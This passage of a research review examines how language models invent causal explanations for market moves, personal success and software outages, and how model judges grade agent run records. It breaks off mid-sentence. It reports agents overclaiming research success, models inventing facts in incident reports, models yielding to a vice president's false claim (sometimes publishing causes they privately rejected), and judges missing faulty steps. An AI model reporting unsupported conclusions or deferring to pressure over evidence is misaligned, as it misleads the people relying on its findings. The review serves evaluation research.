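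The agents' standards also depended on what they were told about earlier research. In a separate set of samples, some with a real signal and some without, Opus 5.5 claimed success 46% of the time under neutral instructions, 61% when told that earlier research pointed to a real signal, and 32% when told that success was very unlikely. Sol and Terra shifted even more. Some response to earlier evidence is reasonable, but the optimistic statement about earlier research also led to more claims of success in samples with no signal. A prompt that introduces a drug as a possible cure could have a similar effect even on a model that can calculate both recovery rates.

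## Explaining market moves and personal success

In the tests on useless drugs and shuffled data, researchers knew there was no effect to find, so they could count every claimed effect as a mistake. Nobody knows for certain why a share price fell on a particular day or why one student won a competition, so researchers can't check a model's explanations of these events the same way. Chance plays a large part in both, yet a model that looks for a cause can nearly always find a possible one.

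Suppose that a price moves at random after ten relevant news stories, each equally likely to favour a rise or a fall. The chance that at least one story fits the move is:

1 − (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

A story that merely points in the right direction is therefore almost worthless as evidence of a cause.

### One story from scattered signals

*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls a model's tendency to produce causal stories that the evidence doesn't justify "narrative bias". The paper attributes this bias to training, which it says rewards fluency and consistency more than an accurate account of uncertainty. Financial information is noisy and scattered across many sources. When a model summarises a company's call with investors, for example, it may join the pieces into one main story and leave out weak signs of trouble that don't fit.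 This makes the summary easier to act on but less faithful to the call. The paper also warns that a model's written reasoning may be a justification composed after the fact, and that a story fitted to past prices will fail when the market changes.

Kong and colleagues argue for all of this without running an experiment on narrative bias, though they cite other people's work for some of the steps, such as a 2025 finding by Alessa and colleagues that models tend to make neutral or negative text more positive when they summarize it. The step from training to bias is weaker, because a model that learns to predict text should also learn to hedge where writers hedge. The habits of financial journalists may matter more, since market reports routinely attach a reason to the day's move.

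Kong and colleagues measured attention to the problem and concern about it, but not how often models invent causes. They reviewed 164 conference papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025, looking for five biases, and found that no single bias came up in more than 28% of the papers. They also surveyed researchers and practitioners. Of the 50 who answered every required question, 60% rated narrative bias "very" or "extremely" critical to the reliability of models in real financial decisions.

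Their proposed test could answer that question. An evaluator would give the system scrambled or irrelevant inputs and check whether it still produced a confident trade or a detailed causal story, which would have to be wrong.

### News matched to moves in prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A contract's price, between 0 and 1, serves as the traders' estimate of the event's probability. In *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match news to price changes on two such markets, Kalshi and Polymarket. They gave the model each price change and had it score news articles from the preceding days as possible causes. Each change had an average of 10.6 candidate articles on Kalshi and 13.1 on Polymarket.

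The prompt contained sensible precautions. The model had to judge whether the article would push the price in the observed direction, whether the price would have moved about as much without it, and whether the article contained information that would change traders' minds. The model was also warned that most articles deserve a low score and told not to feel pressured to find a connection.

One convincing result involves a contract on whether the Bank of Japan would raise interest rates by 0.21 to 0.40 percentage points at its December 2025 meeting. The contract's price jumped from 0.690 to 0.844 after an article reported that the bank would weigh the pros and cons of an increase. The model scored the article 0.95 out of 1. The article came first, concerned the same decision and gave traders a reason to expect a rate increase, so it plausibly explains the jump, although Yu and colleagues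 stress that the method can't prove causation.

Another contract was a bet on whether the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000 by the end of 2026. The contract's price fell from 0.320 to 0.225 and later recovered. The model gave a score of 0.75 to an article reporting that Ethereum was trading flat, although the prompt reserved scores that high for strong contributors with a clear causal mechanism. It also repeatedly chose this article as the cause of price changes in other Ethereum contracts, whether their prices had risen or fallen. News that Ethereum's price has barely changed gives traders little reason to buy or sell any of these contracts, although other news could reasonably push two contracts in opposite directions if one pays out on a rise and the other on a fall. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model chose the article because it was on the same topic, not because it explained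 the price changes.

A comparison of two models from Alibaba's Qwen family gives a better idea of how common such mistakes are than two examples can. The larger, Qwen3.5-397B, found a news cause for 11.9% of the price changes, and the smaller, Qwen3-32B, found one for 47.8%. For at least a third of the changes, the smaller model supplied a cause where the larger one found none. There is some reason to trust the larger model more. It found causes less often on Polymarket (10%) than on Kalshi (19%), and large moves reversed more often on Polymarket (42%) than on Kalshi (17%). A price that soon returns to its old level was probably not responding to lasting news.

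The way Yu and colleagues combine the scores can also give too much credit to weak candidates. They convert each article's score *s* into odds and compare the total with a fixed value of 1 for "no news":

Share of credit for "no news" = 1 / (1 + sum of *s* / (1 − *s*) over all articles)

Suppose ten articles score 0.20 each, which on the prompt's scale means they share the contract's topic but offer no specific causal mechanism. "No news" then gets 1 / (1 + 10 × 0.25), or 29%, of the credit, and the ten articles together get the other 71%.

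Yu and colleagues used the matched articles to train a smaller model to forecast price changes. It correctly predicted the direction of 84.5% of the Kalshi changes for which the matching model had found a cause, but only 58.9% of all Kalshi changes. The higher figure overstates the smaller model's forecasting ability, because the matching model was shown each change and told to reject any article that pointed the other way. In the cases it selected, the article's tone would often be enough to reveal the direction.

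### The same explanation for 87 events

A model might also invent causes when it doesn't know the result. *Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 937 news events from 2018 to 2025. For each event, the models saw a short description and the previous 63 trading days of prices for 20 financial indicators, such as gold, oil and the dollar. They then had to produce a causal graph, with arrows from the event to the indicators it would affect, and from those indicators to others. Each arrow was labelled up or down and had a brief explanation. The models didn't see what prices did next, although they may have remembered some of those prices from training.

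Nobody knows the true graph for a market event, so Zheng and colleagues tested whether the graphs improved forecasts. A separate model forecast the next 7 or 15 days from the earlier prices, first without the graph and then with it. The table shows how much adding the graph changed the average forecast error (negative is better). It also shows how often each model reused an explanation word for word for the same arrow in different events.

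| Model | Change in forecast error | Reuse, effects of the event itself | Reuse, effects of one indicator on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +3.95% | 12.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.86% | 0.05% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.90% | 17.8% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.32% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.51% | 58.1% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.72% | 42.7% | 34.4% |

Four models' graphs made the forecasts significantly worse. Only Llama 3.3 70B's graphs reduced the average error, but they worsened forecasts of the overall distribution of returns. The forecasting model was able to benefit from good graphs, since graphs built from what prices did after the event cut its error by 13.6%. It would be unfair to hold graphs drawn in advance to that standard, however, and even a correct account of one event might do little to improve a two-week price forecast, because many other events also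 affect prices.

The two Llama models, which date from 2024, gave the most repetitive explanations. Llama 3.1 8B gave the explanation "Investors seek safe-haven assets, increasing gold demand" for 87 different events. A repeated explanation can still be correct, since the same mechanism can operate many times. Llama 3.3 70B repeated itself often but produced the most useful graphs, as measured by average error. The settings may also have contributed to the repetition, because Zheng and colleagues ran the Llama and Qwen models without randomness in their choice of words.

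But the explanation about gold fits some of the 87 events badly. When Russia announced in February 2022 that it was withdrawing some troops from the Ukrainian border, an analyst thought this sign of easing tension had cooled demand for gold. During the market crash of March 2020, another of the events, investors were selling gold to raise cash. In other cases the model contradicted itself. For news that the British politician Jeremy Hunt had refused to rule out sanctions against China, Llama 3.1 8B wrote that the dollar would strengthen, but marked the arrow as a fall. Such an explanation can sound reasonable without having any connection to the model's own prediction.

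GPT-5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash repeated themselves much less, but their graphs didn't improve the forecasts of individual indicators either. Varied wording makes a formulaic explanation harder to spot but no more accurate.

### Ability, effort, difficulty or luck

Luck can produce impressive personal records as well as market moves. Suppose that each year, 1,000 fund managers each have an even chance of beating the market, whatever they do. About 31 (1,000 / 2⁵) will beat it five years in a row. Each of the 31 will look talented to anyone who doesn't know how many others tried.

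*Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) tested how models explain individual success and failure. It used 400 one-line templates, half about successes and half about failures, in ten areas such as education, sport and healthcare. In one, a person wins a national maths competition, and in another, a person fails a final maths exam. Varying the person's name and their stated nationality, race or religion gave about 140,000 prompts. The model had to choose one of four causes: effort, ability, the difficulty of the task, or luck.

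The main measure compares personal causes with outside ones, using the probability that the model gives to each answer:

*d* = (P(effort) + P(ability)) − (P(difficulty) + P(luck))

If a model gives effort 45%, ability 25%, difficulty 10% and luck 20%, then *d* = 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. A model that gives difficulty 30% and luck 0% gets the same score, so *d* can't show whether a model neglects luck.

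Raj and colleagues give rankings and charts for each of the four causes but no percentages, so their results show which causes each model favoured but not how often it chose luck. Aya Expanse 8B, the smallest of the three main models, relied most on luck and task difficulty for both successes and failures, and least on ability. Qwen-32B and Llama 3.3 70B relied most on effort and least on task difficulty, although Qwen also often put failures down to luck. A comparison of three sizes of Llama gave a similar pattern, with the smaller models favouring luck or difficulty more and the largest favouring effort or ability more. The Aya and Llama models date from 2024, so newer models may choose differently.

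The prompt gives only the outcome, that somebody won or failed, which is no basis for choosing any of the four causes, and the model had no option to say that it couldn't tell. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct answer. A preference for effort is therefore a default explanation of success. The experiment can't show how far that explanation departs from the truth, so it doesn't show that the larger models explain success better or that they underrate luck.

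A model can still be inconsistent, for example by changing the cause when only the person's identity changes. Raj and colleagues report many such differences. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women got more explanations based on effort or ability than men from the same groups. But the significance tests for people described on their own provide limited support. Between 78% and 89% of the scores differed significantly from zero after a correction for the number of tests, which shows only that the model favoured either personal or outside causes for a given group, not that it treated two groups differently. Trivial changes in wording also had some effect. When the researchers reworded 15 nationalities, for example from "a British" to "who is British", Llama 3.3 70B gave the same cause in 80% to 99% of cases, depending on the nationality and subject.

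### An explanation written for a different case

When no true cause is recorded, one way to test an explanation is to swap it for one from another case. A useful explanation should help a reader more than the substitute does. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. A conventional forecasting program made the predictions, and a standard method calculated how much each input, such as the previous week's use, had contributed. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then turned these figures into written explanations.

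The same two models were also the readers, and no people took part. They judged how far off each forecast was by choosing one of four ranges of error. In every condition they saw the inputs, how much each one contributed to the forecast, and the forecasting program's general accuracy. For some judgments they also saw the real explanation, and for others a placebo, an explanation of the forecast for a different week.

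| What the model judge also saw | Correct range | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| The real explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| An explanation of a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could easily have arisen by chance. The real explanation significantly raised the judges' confidence. The placebo's effect fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.051), and the two kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly. Lukassen and colleagues infer that the presence of an explanation raises confidence more than its content does.

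The accuracy result is weaker than it looks, because the judges may have been unable to do the task even with an excellent explanation. The error was between 5% and 15% for 29 of the 60 forecasts, so a judge that always chose that range would have been right 48.3% of the time, more often than the models were in any condition. The real explanations also mostly restated figures that the judges already had.

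In a further experiment, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the forecasting program's inputs by making past electricity use unusually low in cold seasons and unusually high in warm ones. They then asked the judges whether each resulting forecast was reliable. The judges spotted 30% of the unreliable forecasts without an explanation, but only 15% with one. The explanations described the calculation accurately but presented the absurd inputs as normal, which apparently reassured the judges.

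GPT-4o dates from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, and newer models may be harder to mislead. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be easier to mislead than their model judges, but they haven't tested this. For now, a company that uses one model to explain a market move and another to check the explanation shouldn't count the second model's confidence as independent support.

### Listing events without naming a cause

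One way to avoid invented causes is to forbid causal claims. *Stock Pattern Assistant (SPA)* (Neela, 2025) describes a system that does this for share prices. It divides a price history into unbroken runs of daily rises or daily falls, then lists the public events during each run or within a few trading days before or after it. A language model turns the list into a short description. The prompt allows phrases such as "coincided with" but not "caused", and rules out predictions and information from outside the list.

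A reader can check every statement in such a description against a calendar, which is useful in a compliance review. Neela tried the system on about six months of prices for four American companies, including Apple and Nvidia. The events were prepared samples of typical company news rather than a live feed, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the system would select from the hundreds of stories a large company can generate.

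The restriction also doesn't stop readers from inferring a cause, because people tend to assume that an event mentioned in a description of a price rise is related to the rise. Neela's time window makes this worse because it typically extends one to three trading days beyond each end of a run, so the list can include events that happened after the price had moved. If every run lasted two days and the window added three days at each end, each event would fall within the windows of four consecutive runs. Since rises and falls alternate, the system would list the same event beside two rises and two falls. The Ethereum article had much the same role, but with a causal claim attached.

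The main drawback is that a system that isn't allowed to discuss causes can't tell users why a price jumped, which is what most of them want to know. An analyst can to some extent separate the likely causes from the coincidences by checking whether the news came before the jump, whether it was a surprise and whether related prices moved too. The system would describe the Bank of Japan article and the Ethereum article in the same words, as coinciding with a change in price.

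## Finding the root cause of software outages

Engineers can often establish why a software system failed by reversing a suspected change and seeing whether the system recovers. Researchers can also break a test system on purpose and ask a model to find the fault. They can therefore compare a model's causal explanation of an outage with a known cause, which wasn't possible in the market studies.

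A large website typically consists of many small programs, called services, that send requests to one another. When one breaks, the services that depend on it start to fail too, so the first alert may come from a service with no fault of its own. Root cause analysis means tracing a failure back from its symptoms to the fault that started it. Engineers mainly use metrics (measurements such as requests per minute), logs (lines of text that each program writes as it runs) and traces (records of which service sent requests to which).

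### From an alert to a cause

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an outage in a test version of an online shop. The address of the inventory service no longer led to any running copy of its program, so the shopping cart service couldn't connect to it. The cart's error rate rose about nineteenfold, but the inventory service recorded no errors because requests had stopped reaching it.

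GPT-6 Luna, a mid-tier OpenAI model, found the cause with 31 database queries, which came down to four main steps:

1. It counted failed requests by service, which pointed to the cart.
2. It searched the logs for errors and found 1,291 lines in which the cart failed to connect to inventory.
3. It checked inventory's traffic, which had fallen from about 1,450 requests a minute to none.
4. It checked inventory's own logs and its links to other services, then named inventory as the cause.

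An investigator who stops after the first step could plausibly but wrongly conclude that the cart is failing because it is itself broken. Two published diagnostic agents running on the same model gave that answer. One followed a standard procedure that doesn't include reading logs. The other followed the chain of requests and checked only the requests each service received, so it couldn't detect a service that had stopped receiving any. Two statistical methods did no better because they look for unusually high measurements. Inventory's request count had dropped, so it ranked second to last among 373 candidates.

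### Where a wrong story can enter

Experienced people also mistake symptoms for causes. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu et al., 2026) describes a real outage at a large cloud company. The engineer on call saw the number of active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 while the database rejected new connections, and concluded that the database was at fault. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database hadn't helped. Elsewhere in the system, one program's processor use had jumped from 1.6% to 98%, and restarting it ended the outage. The drop in sessions was real but had not caused the outage. The mistake was discovered only because people acted on the engineer's explanation and nothing improved. An explanation written after the outage is never tested this way.

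An AI agent in the same study blamed the wrong machine because its count of network errors had risen the most, but that count is always erratic when the system is busy. The true cause was an overloaded processor elsewhere, whose readings had risen by a smaller amount but from almost zero. Huang and colleagues compare the agent to a capable engineer who has just joined the team and doesn't yet know which readings to ignore.

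An investigation can also produce misleading evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a test of diagnostic agents, gives the example of an agent that checks a connection using the wrong port number. The check fails, and the agent may mistake this failure for a symptom of the outage.

The question may also mislead a model by assuming that there was an incident. *Causely* (2026), a company's study of its own diagnostic software, asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for the root cause of an incident that had never happened. Codex linked connection errors in the checkout logs to another program's restart 74 minutes earlier. This is one example, and the company has an interest in showing that agents fail without its product. But the risk is general, because the logs of a large system nearly always contain some real error, just as ten news stories nearly always include one that fits a price move.

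### Sixteen kinds of reasoning failure

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) studied such mistakes in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, running 48,000 simulated investigations based on 300 recorded faults in two systems. They tested six open models from 2024 and 2025, with 3 to 104 billion parameters, that a company can run on its own machines. None was among the leading models, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well current models perform.

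The researchers gave the models alerts prepared from the raw records and a map of each system's components. The models worked in three ways. They answered at once from all the information, alternated between reasoning and looking things up, or wrote a plan and then carried it out. One model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, could only answer at once. A correct answer had to name both the faulty component and the type of fault. The table shows how often the first answer from Qwen 3 32B, the best model overall, was correct.

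| System | Answering at once | Looking things up | Planning first | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroSS, 24 components | 31% | 29% | 24% | 2% |
| Online Boutique, 60 components | 1.9% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The models were better at describing a possible route for a fault than at finding its true cause. Each answer included a route by which the fault had supposedly spread, and the researchers checked whether the system's components were connected that way. When Llama 3.3 planned first, its leading answer gave a possible route in 72% of the MicroSS runs but the right cause in only 23%.

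GPT-5 then checked the written reasoning from 3,073 runs for 16 kinds of failure. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of its assessments and found them reliable.

| Area | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|
| General reasoning | Inventing evidence; getting the order of events wrong; claiming causal links without support; relying on weak evidence; settling on one explanation too early; using invalid logic; contradicting itself |
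| Diagnosing software | Misreading a metric; blaming the component that reports a symptom; singling out one copy of a program without evidence; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
| Conducting the investigation | Keeping a belief that later evidence contradicts; treating assumed results as real; speculating at length; repeating steps without progress; making arithmetic mistakes |

The average run contained about five reasoning errors. Four types best predicted a wrong answer: settling on one explanation too early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily and keeping a contradicted belief. Runs with any one of these were at least 45% less likely to be correct than runs without it. Difficult cases may partly explain the link, since they could cause both poor reasoning and wrong answers.

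Runs in which a model blamed the component that reported the symptom were more often correct than other runs. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the study's design, which required three possible causes from each run. A model whose first answer was correct often had to add two less plausible ones. GPT-5 then marked the run as flawed even though it also contained the correct cause. The result is therefore not evidence that this mistake is harmless.

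### How newer models do

Accuracy is much higher in newer models. Bi and colleagues tested six models from 2026 on 90 cases from eight public collections. GPT-6.1 Sol, working through Codex, named the right component first in 87.0% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 86.7%. Random guessing would have been right in 5.5%. The researchers' budget didn't cover some leading models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Opus.

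The stronger models also investigated more efficiently. Sol examined fewer components than Luna and was right 14 to 18 percentage points more often. Giving a model more time to reason added only two to four points. Sol was also more consistent, which matters because an engineer will probably ask only once. In three identical sets of runs with Codex, Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76%, while Sol stayed between 86.7% and 87.8%.

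In Huang and colleagues' study, published only two months earlier, GPT-5.5 with Codex averaged 51.2% on two of the same collections. Better models probably don't explain the whole difference, because Bi and colleagues removed cases with several faults, contradictory labels or no visible evidence of the fault, keeping only 348 of the 542 they screened. Real outages include all of these problems. The cases are also public, so the newer models may have been trained on some of the answers.

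Knowledge of the particular system also helps. Huang and colleagues built a tool that draws lessons from an agent's earlier diagnoses and gives them to the agent during later ones. Across four models, the tool raised average accuracy from 36.1% to 59.0%.

The possible savings in time look large. Sol needed an average of 45 seconds per case to reach 85.6% accuracy by writing database queries, whereas an engineer may need tens of minutes to locate a fault. But the 45 seconds don't include checking the answer or making the repair, and the test gave the model the period of the outage and a list of possible culprits. Wrong answers also cost time, as the half hour spent on the healthy database shows. Suppose that a right answer saves an engineer 20 minutes and a wrong one wastes 30:

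Average time saved = (share right × 20) − (share wrong × 30)

The engineer saves an average of 12.5 minutes per outage at 85% accuracy but loses an average of 4.5 minutes at 51%. These savings and losses are invented. Measuring the real ones would require comparing working teams with and without the tool, which neither study did.

A model can also name the right cause without having established it. In one case from Cloud-OpsBench, an agent correctly reported that two labels in the system's settings didn't match, but it had never looked up one of them. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a similar finding from *OpenRCA 2.0*, another outage test, where many correct answers lacked supporting evidence. An engineer who receives such an answer can make the right repair, but nobody has checked the explanation.

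One remedy is to make the agent record what is still uncertain. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 66 real incidents with a system that lists the evidence, the competing explanations, any conflicts between them and the checks still to do. The system scored higher on both its answers and its process than a version without this record. It also closed slightly fewer cases, which is reasonable if the evidence in the cases it left open didn't settle the cause.

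### Invented causes in incident reports

A model that reads only a written account of an outage can't test its first idea against the system's records, as an agent with access to them can. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that revealed the cause or the repair, condensed each report with GPT-4.1, and asked eight models to state the cause.

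The researchers checked 375 answers by hand, covering 125 incidents and three models from 2025: GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. Of these answers, 99 (26.4%) were correct, and only seven of those matched the true cause precisely. Among the 276 wrong answers, 84 contained invented facts and 73 contained faulty reasoning. The models declined to name a cause in just 16 answers.

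Accuracy was low partly because, with the clues removed, many summaries probably didn't contain enough information for even an expert to identify the cause. Declining to answer would have been best in those cases, but the models declined only 4% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how readily the models supply a cause than of how well they diagnose outages.

For example, a Google incident in July 2022 left customers unable to attach files to support requests for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between machines. The model blamed a failure of the upload function, probably due to "the backend service, API, or database". The first part of this answer repeats the symptom, and the second could refer to much of the software behind any website.

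This answer still scored well on the automatic measures, which compare its text with the engineers' description of the cause. Tran and colleagues explain that such descriptions often have the form "A due to B", where A is what users noticed and B is the cause. The summary already contains A, so a model can match half of the engineers' description with no information about B.

A made-up example shows how far this can go. ROUGE-L, one of the measures, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. In its simplest form, the score is:

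ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the fraction of words in the model's answer that also appear in the official description, and R is the fraction of words in the official description that also appear in the model's answer. Suppose the official description is "File uploads failed due to a configuration change".

| Model's answer | Right cause? | Shared words | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "File uploads failed due to a database error" | No | 6 | 75% |
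| "A bad settings update broke attachments" | Yes | 1 | 14% |

BERTScore seems to have a similar problem, even though it is designed to compare meaning rather than exact words. GPT-4.1 averaged about 81 out of 100 on it, although only 27% of its hand-checked causes were right. All eight models averaged between 77 and 82 on each of the five sets of reports. A company that chose a model by these scores could easily end up with the one that is best at describing symptoms rather than finding causes.

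### When a colleague has already named the cause

People investigating an outage often hear an explanation before they look at any evidence. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, staged a 47-minute failure of a payments system to see whether models would check such an explanation. An internal software update had cut the maximum number of database connections from 200 to 20. A colleague, played by GPT-5.6 Sol, blamed an outside vendor instead.

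The model under test had to review this claim and publish an official cause, and it could open at most two records. The logs showed that the company's own system had run out of connections about two minutes before the vendor's first error. On its status page, the vendor attributed its trouble to a flood of repeated requests from a partner. Ten models carried out 480 reviews, and the researchers varied who the colleague was.

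| Who blamed the vendor | Reviews without any relevant record opened | Reviews that officially blamed the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Vice president with power over the reviewer | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Senior lawyer | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Colleague with no stated position | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Intern | 2.5% | 1.7% |

The models could find the cause by checking the records, so they didn't need to trust a vice president more than an intern. A little extra trust would be reasonable if there were nothing to check, since a vice president may know more. Models that opened no records blamed the vendor in 37 of 42 reviews, compared with 2 of 438 when they opened at least one. The models chose whether to look, so some of this gap may reflect differences between careful and careless models. Even when they opened a record, the models privately held some other wrong view at the end of 18.5% of reviews.

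The vice president's influence went beyond rank, because the instructions gave this colleague control over the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings. They also attached a career risk to opening a restricted record. Opening each such record took 20 simulated minutes, and the deadline was 30 minutes. In a smaller experiment with 48 reviews, Ma and colleagues varied title and power separately. Power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, while the title alone lowered it by 8. With so few reviews, the effect of power was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

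The models published a cause they privately rejected in only 2 of the 120 reviews with the vice president, so when a model blamed the vendor, it had usually come to believe the claim. The models differed widely in how easily they were swayed. When the vice president made the claim, Grok 4.20 Reasoning blamed the vendor in 8 of 12 reviews and GPT-5.6 Terra in none.

Reviews of the vice president's claim were also the fastest, averaging 36 simulated minutes compared with 43 or 44 for the others. A company that judged its reviews by speed would have rated the least careful ones highest.

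Ma and colleagues changed the process to require an independent comparison with the evidence before anything entered the official record. None of the 20 new reviews blamed the vendor, and all produced a complete report. They tested this with only one model, so the benefit for the more susceptible models is uncertain.

### Errors that become believable text

A colleague supplied the false cause in the payments outage, but in a system that contains language models, the failure itself can also produce one. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyses 22 failures in a personal assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. All 22 went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, while the automatic checks showed no problems.

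In one case, the system was supposed to find themes in a collection of notes. An invalid character in a note cut a request short, and the request failed. Because of a bug, the error message went into the results file. The next model in the chain looked for a theme, found a series of platform errors, and wrote an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The user received the analysis in a routine digest. Each model had roughly followed its instructions, and the main fix was a single change that sent error messages to a separate place.

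In another case, the system stored an automatic alert in the user's chat history. About half an hour later the user asked an unrelated question, and the model replied with made-up instructions for dealing with the alert. In a third case, a model saw a list of research papers related to the user's project and announced that the project had been released. Wu counts a fourth case in this group, but an ordinary script, rather than a model, produced the believable text.

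These cases show how such errors arise, but not how common they are. Wu studied only one system, which he had designed himself, and classified the failures with help from Anthropic's Claude but without an independent reviewer. He estimates that a person reading the system's output caught about 70% of the silent failures. That share is high partly because failures that the automatic tests caught straight away didn't count as silent.

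### Why one root cause is seldom enough

Many safety researchers distrust the phrase "root cause" even when the named cause is correct. In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), the physician Richard Cook argued that well-protected systems fail only when several faults, each harmless alone, coincide. If he is right, which fault investigators call the root cause depends more on where they stopped looking than on the accident itself.

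Wu's reviews apply this idea by identifying the event that set off the failure, the weakness that spread it, and whatever kept people from noticing. In the Hugging Face case, the invalid character set off the failure, and the mixing of errors with results spread it. The failure was hard to notice because the finished text looked like any other digest. Removing the invalid character would have fixed that day's problem but left the system open to the next unexpected error. Wu reports that whenever a failure recurred, the earlier repair had dealt only with the triggering event.

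The same questions apply to the payments outage. The cut from 200 connections to 20 is the correct answer in the experiment, but a useful review would also ask why nobody caught a tenfold cut before it went live, and why repeated requests weren't limited. Models get no credit for addressing these questions in the outage tests. Riddell and colleagues used only cases with a single known fault, and *Free to Look, Free to Reason* excluded cases with more than one. This is reasonable for a tool that engineers use during an outage, when they need to know what to repair first. But it means a score of 87% measures how well a model locates a fault, which is only part of explaining why the outage happened.

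Investigators looking for a single cause also tend to settle on a person, such as the engineer who made the change. Many technology companies hold blame-free reviews to counter this, and because people who fear punishment leave things out. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, advises investigators to reconstruct the situation as it looked to the people in it, assuming that their actions made sense to them at the time. This before-the-fact judgment guards against hindsight bias, which Cook called the main obstacle to investigating accidents. A reviewer who knows that an overloaded processor caused the cloud company's outage may wonder how the engineer could have missed it. A fair account would start with what the engineer saw on the screen, which was that the database was losing sessions and rejecting connections.

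Models can help write such an account. Claude helped write all 22 of Wu's reviews, under rules that required a detailed timeline and an explanation of why the failure happened when it did. The review of the 60-day failure of backups to an external disk shows what misled the investigators. The operating system had blocked their diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the investigators recorded as normal. They went through six wrong explanations before they found the block.

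Wu didn't test whether Claude would have included such details without the rules, or whether its reviews were fairer to the people involved than reviews by people alone. CloudIR-Bench doesn't test either question, because its scores compare a model's stated cause and repair with the official ones. Public incident reports would also be poor material for such a test, because engineers write them once they know the cause and may leave out the false leads that a reader would need to understand why the repair took so long.

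## Grading AI agents when the result is visible

An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, leaves a full log of its work, whereas people who review an outage often have to piece together what the engineers saw and did. The agent's log, called a run record or trajectory, contains each step the agent took, what each tool returned and how the task ended. Model judges increasingly read these records because people can't keep up with their number and length.

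Checking every step of an agent's work is slow, while the result often fits on one line, so a judge that sees the result can easily grade by that instead. Suppose a refund agent pays everyone who asks, without checking whether they are eligible. If 90% of them are, it handles 90% of its cases correctly, and a judge that goes by results passes all of those careless runs. Another agent always checks eligibility, but an outage ruins 10% of its cases. The same judge fails those runs even though the agent's work was sound, so both agents score 90%.

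Grading careless runs as successes can do further damage if agents learn from them. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that builds on its own earlier attempts, with a model judge to separate genuine successes from flukes. An example of a fluke is an agent correctly reporting that a place is not on a map without having searched the map properly. When the researchers replaced the judge with plain labels of success or failure, the agent's success rate fell on all five test websites, by 1.8 to 8.5 percentage points, with the largest drop on the map site. The change also removed the judge's written diagnoses of failed attempts, so flukes may account for only part of the drop.

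### Faults that leave the reply unchanged

A judge that reads only a customer's request and the agent's final reply can't tell whether the agent checked that the customer was eligible for a refund. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk to measure what such a judge misses. The desk's written procedure requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and check whether the customer is eligible. The agent must then refund exactly the authorised amount, or escalate the case if the customer isn't eligible. The software allows refunds without any of these checks, as a real payment system would.

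A fixed script produced the correct runs. Mohammadi then made 300 faulty runs, each by changing one step of a correct run and replaying the actions, so every faulty run has a matching correct one. Four of the six kinds of fault leave the reply unchanged. In these, the agent looks up the order again instead of the policy, looks up the policy for an invented product, skips the eligibility check, or refunds the wrong amount. In the other two, the agent stops early and sends a holding message, or adds an invented promise to its reply.

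Qwen2.5 14B, a small model from 2024, judged the runs in two ways. As a reply-only judge, it read only the request and the reply. As a step judge, it read the whole record, with instructions to check each step. The table shows the share of faulty runs it flagged and how far that exceeds the share for their correct twins.

| Planted fault | Runs | Reply-only judge: flagged | Reply-only judge: excess over twins | Step judge: flagged | Step judge: excess over twins |
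|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply unchanged, case still ends correctly | 125 | 43% | 0 points | 100% | 100 points |
| Reply unchanged, wrong refund | 75 | 73% | 0 points | 100% | 100 points |
| Invented promise in the reply | 50 | 50% | 16 points | 18% | 18 points |
| Agent stops early | 50 | 100% | 66 points | 96% | 96 points |

The reply-only judge flagged 73% of the wrong refunds, but it flagged their correct twins just as often because it was reading the same text. Its decisions depended on the type of case. For instance, it objected to 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds. Two months later, Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model. For each kind of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge now flagged between 20% and 26% of cases, compared with 34% to 76% before, and it still could not tell the faulty cases from their twins.

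In ordinary use, most of this judge's flags would be false alarms. It flagged 61.3% of all the faulty runs and 33% of the correct ones. If 5% of an agent's runs were faulty:

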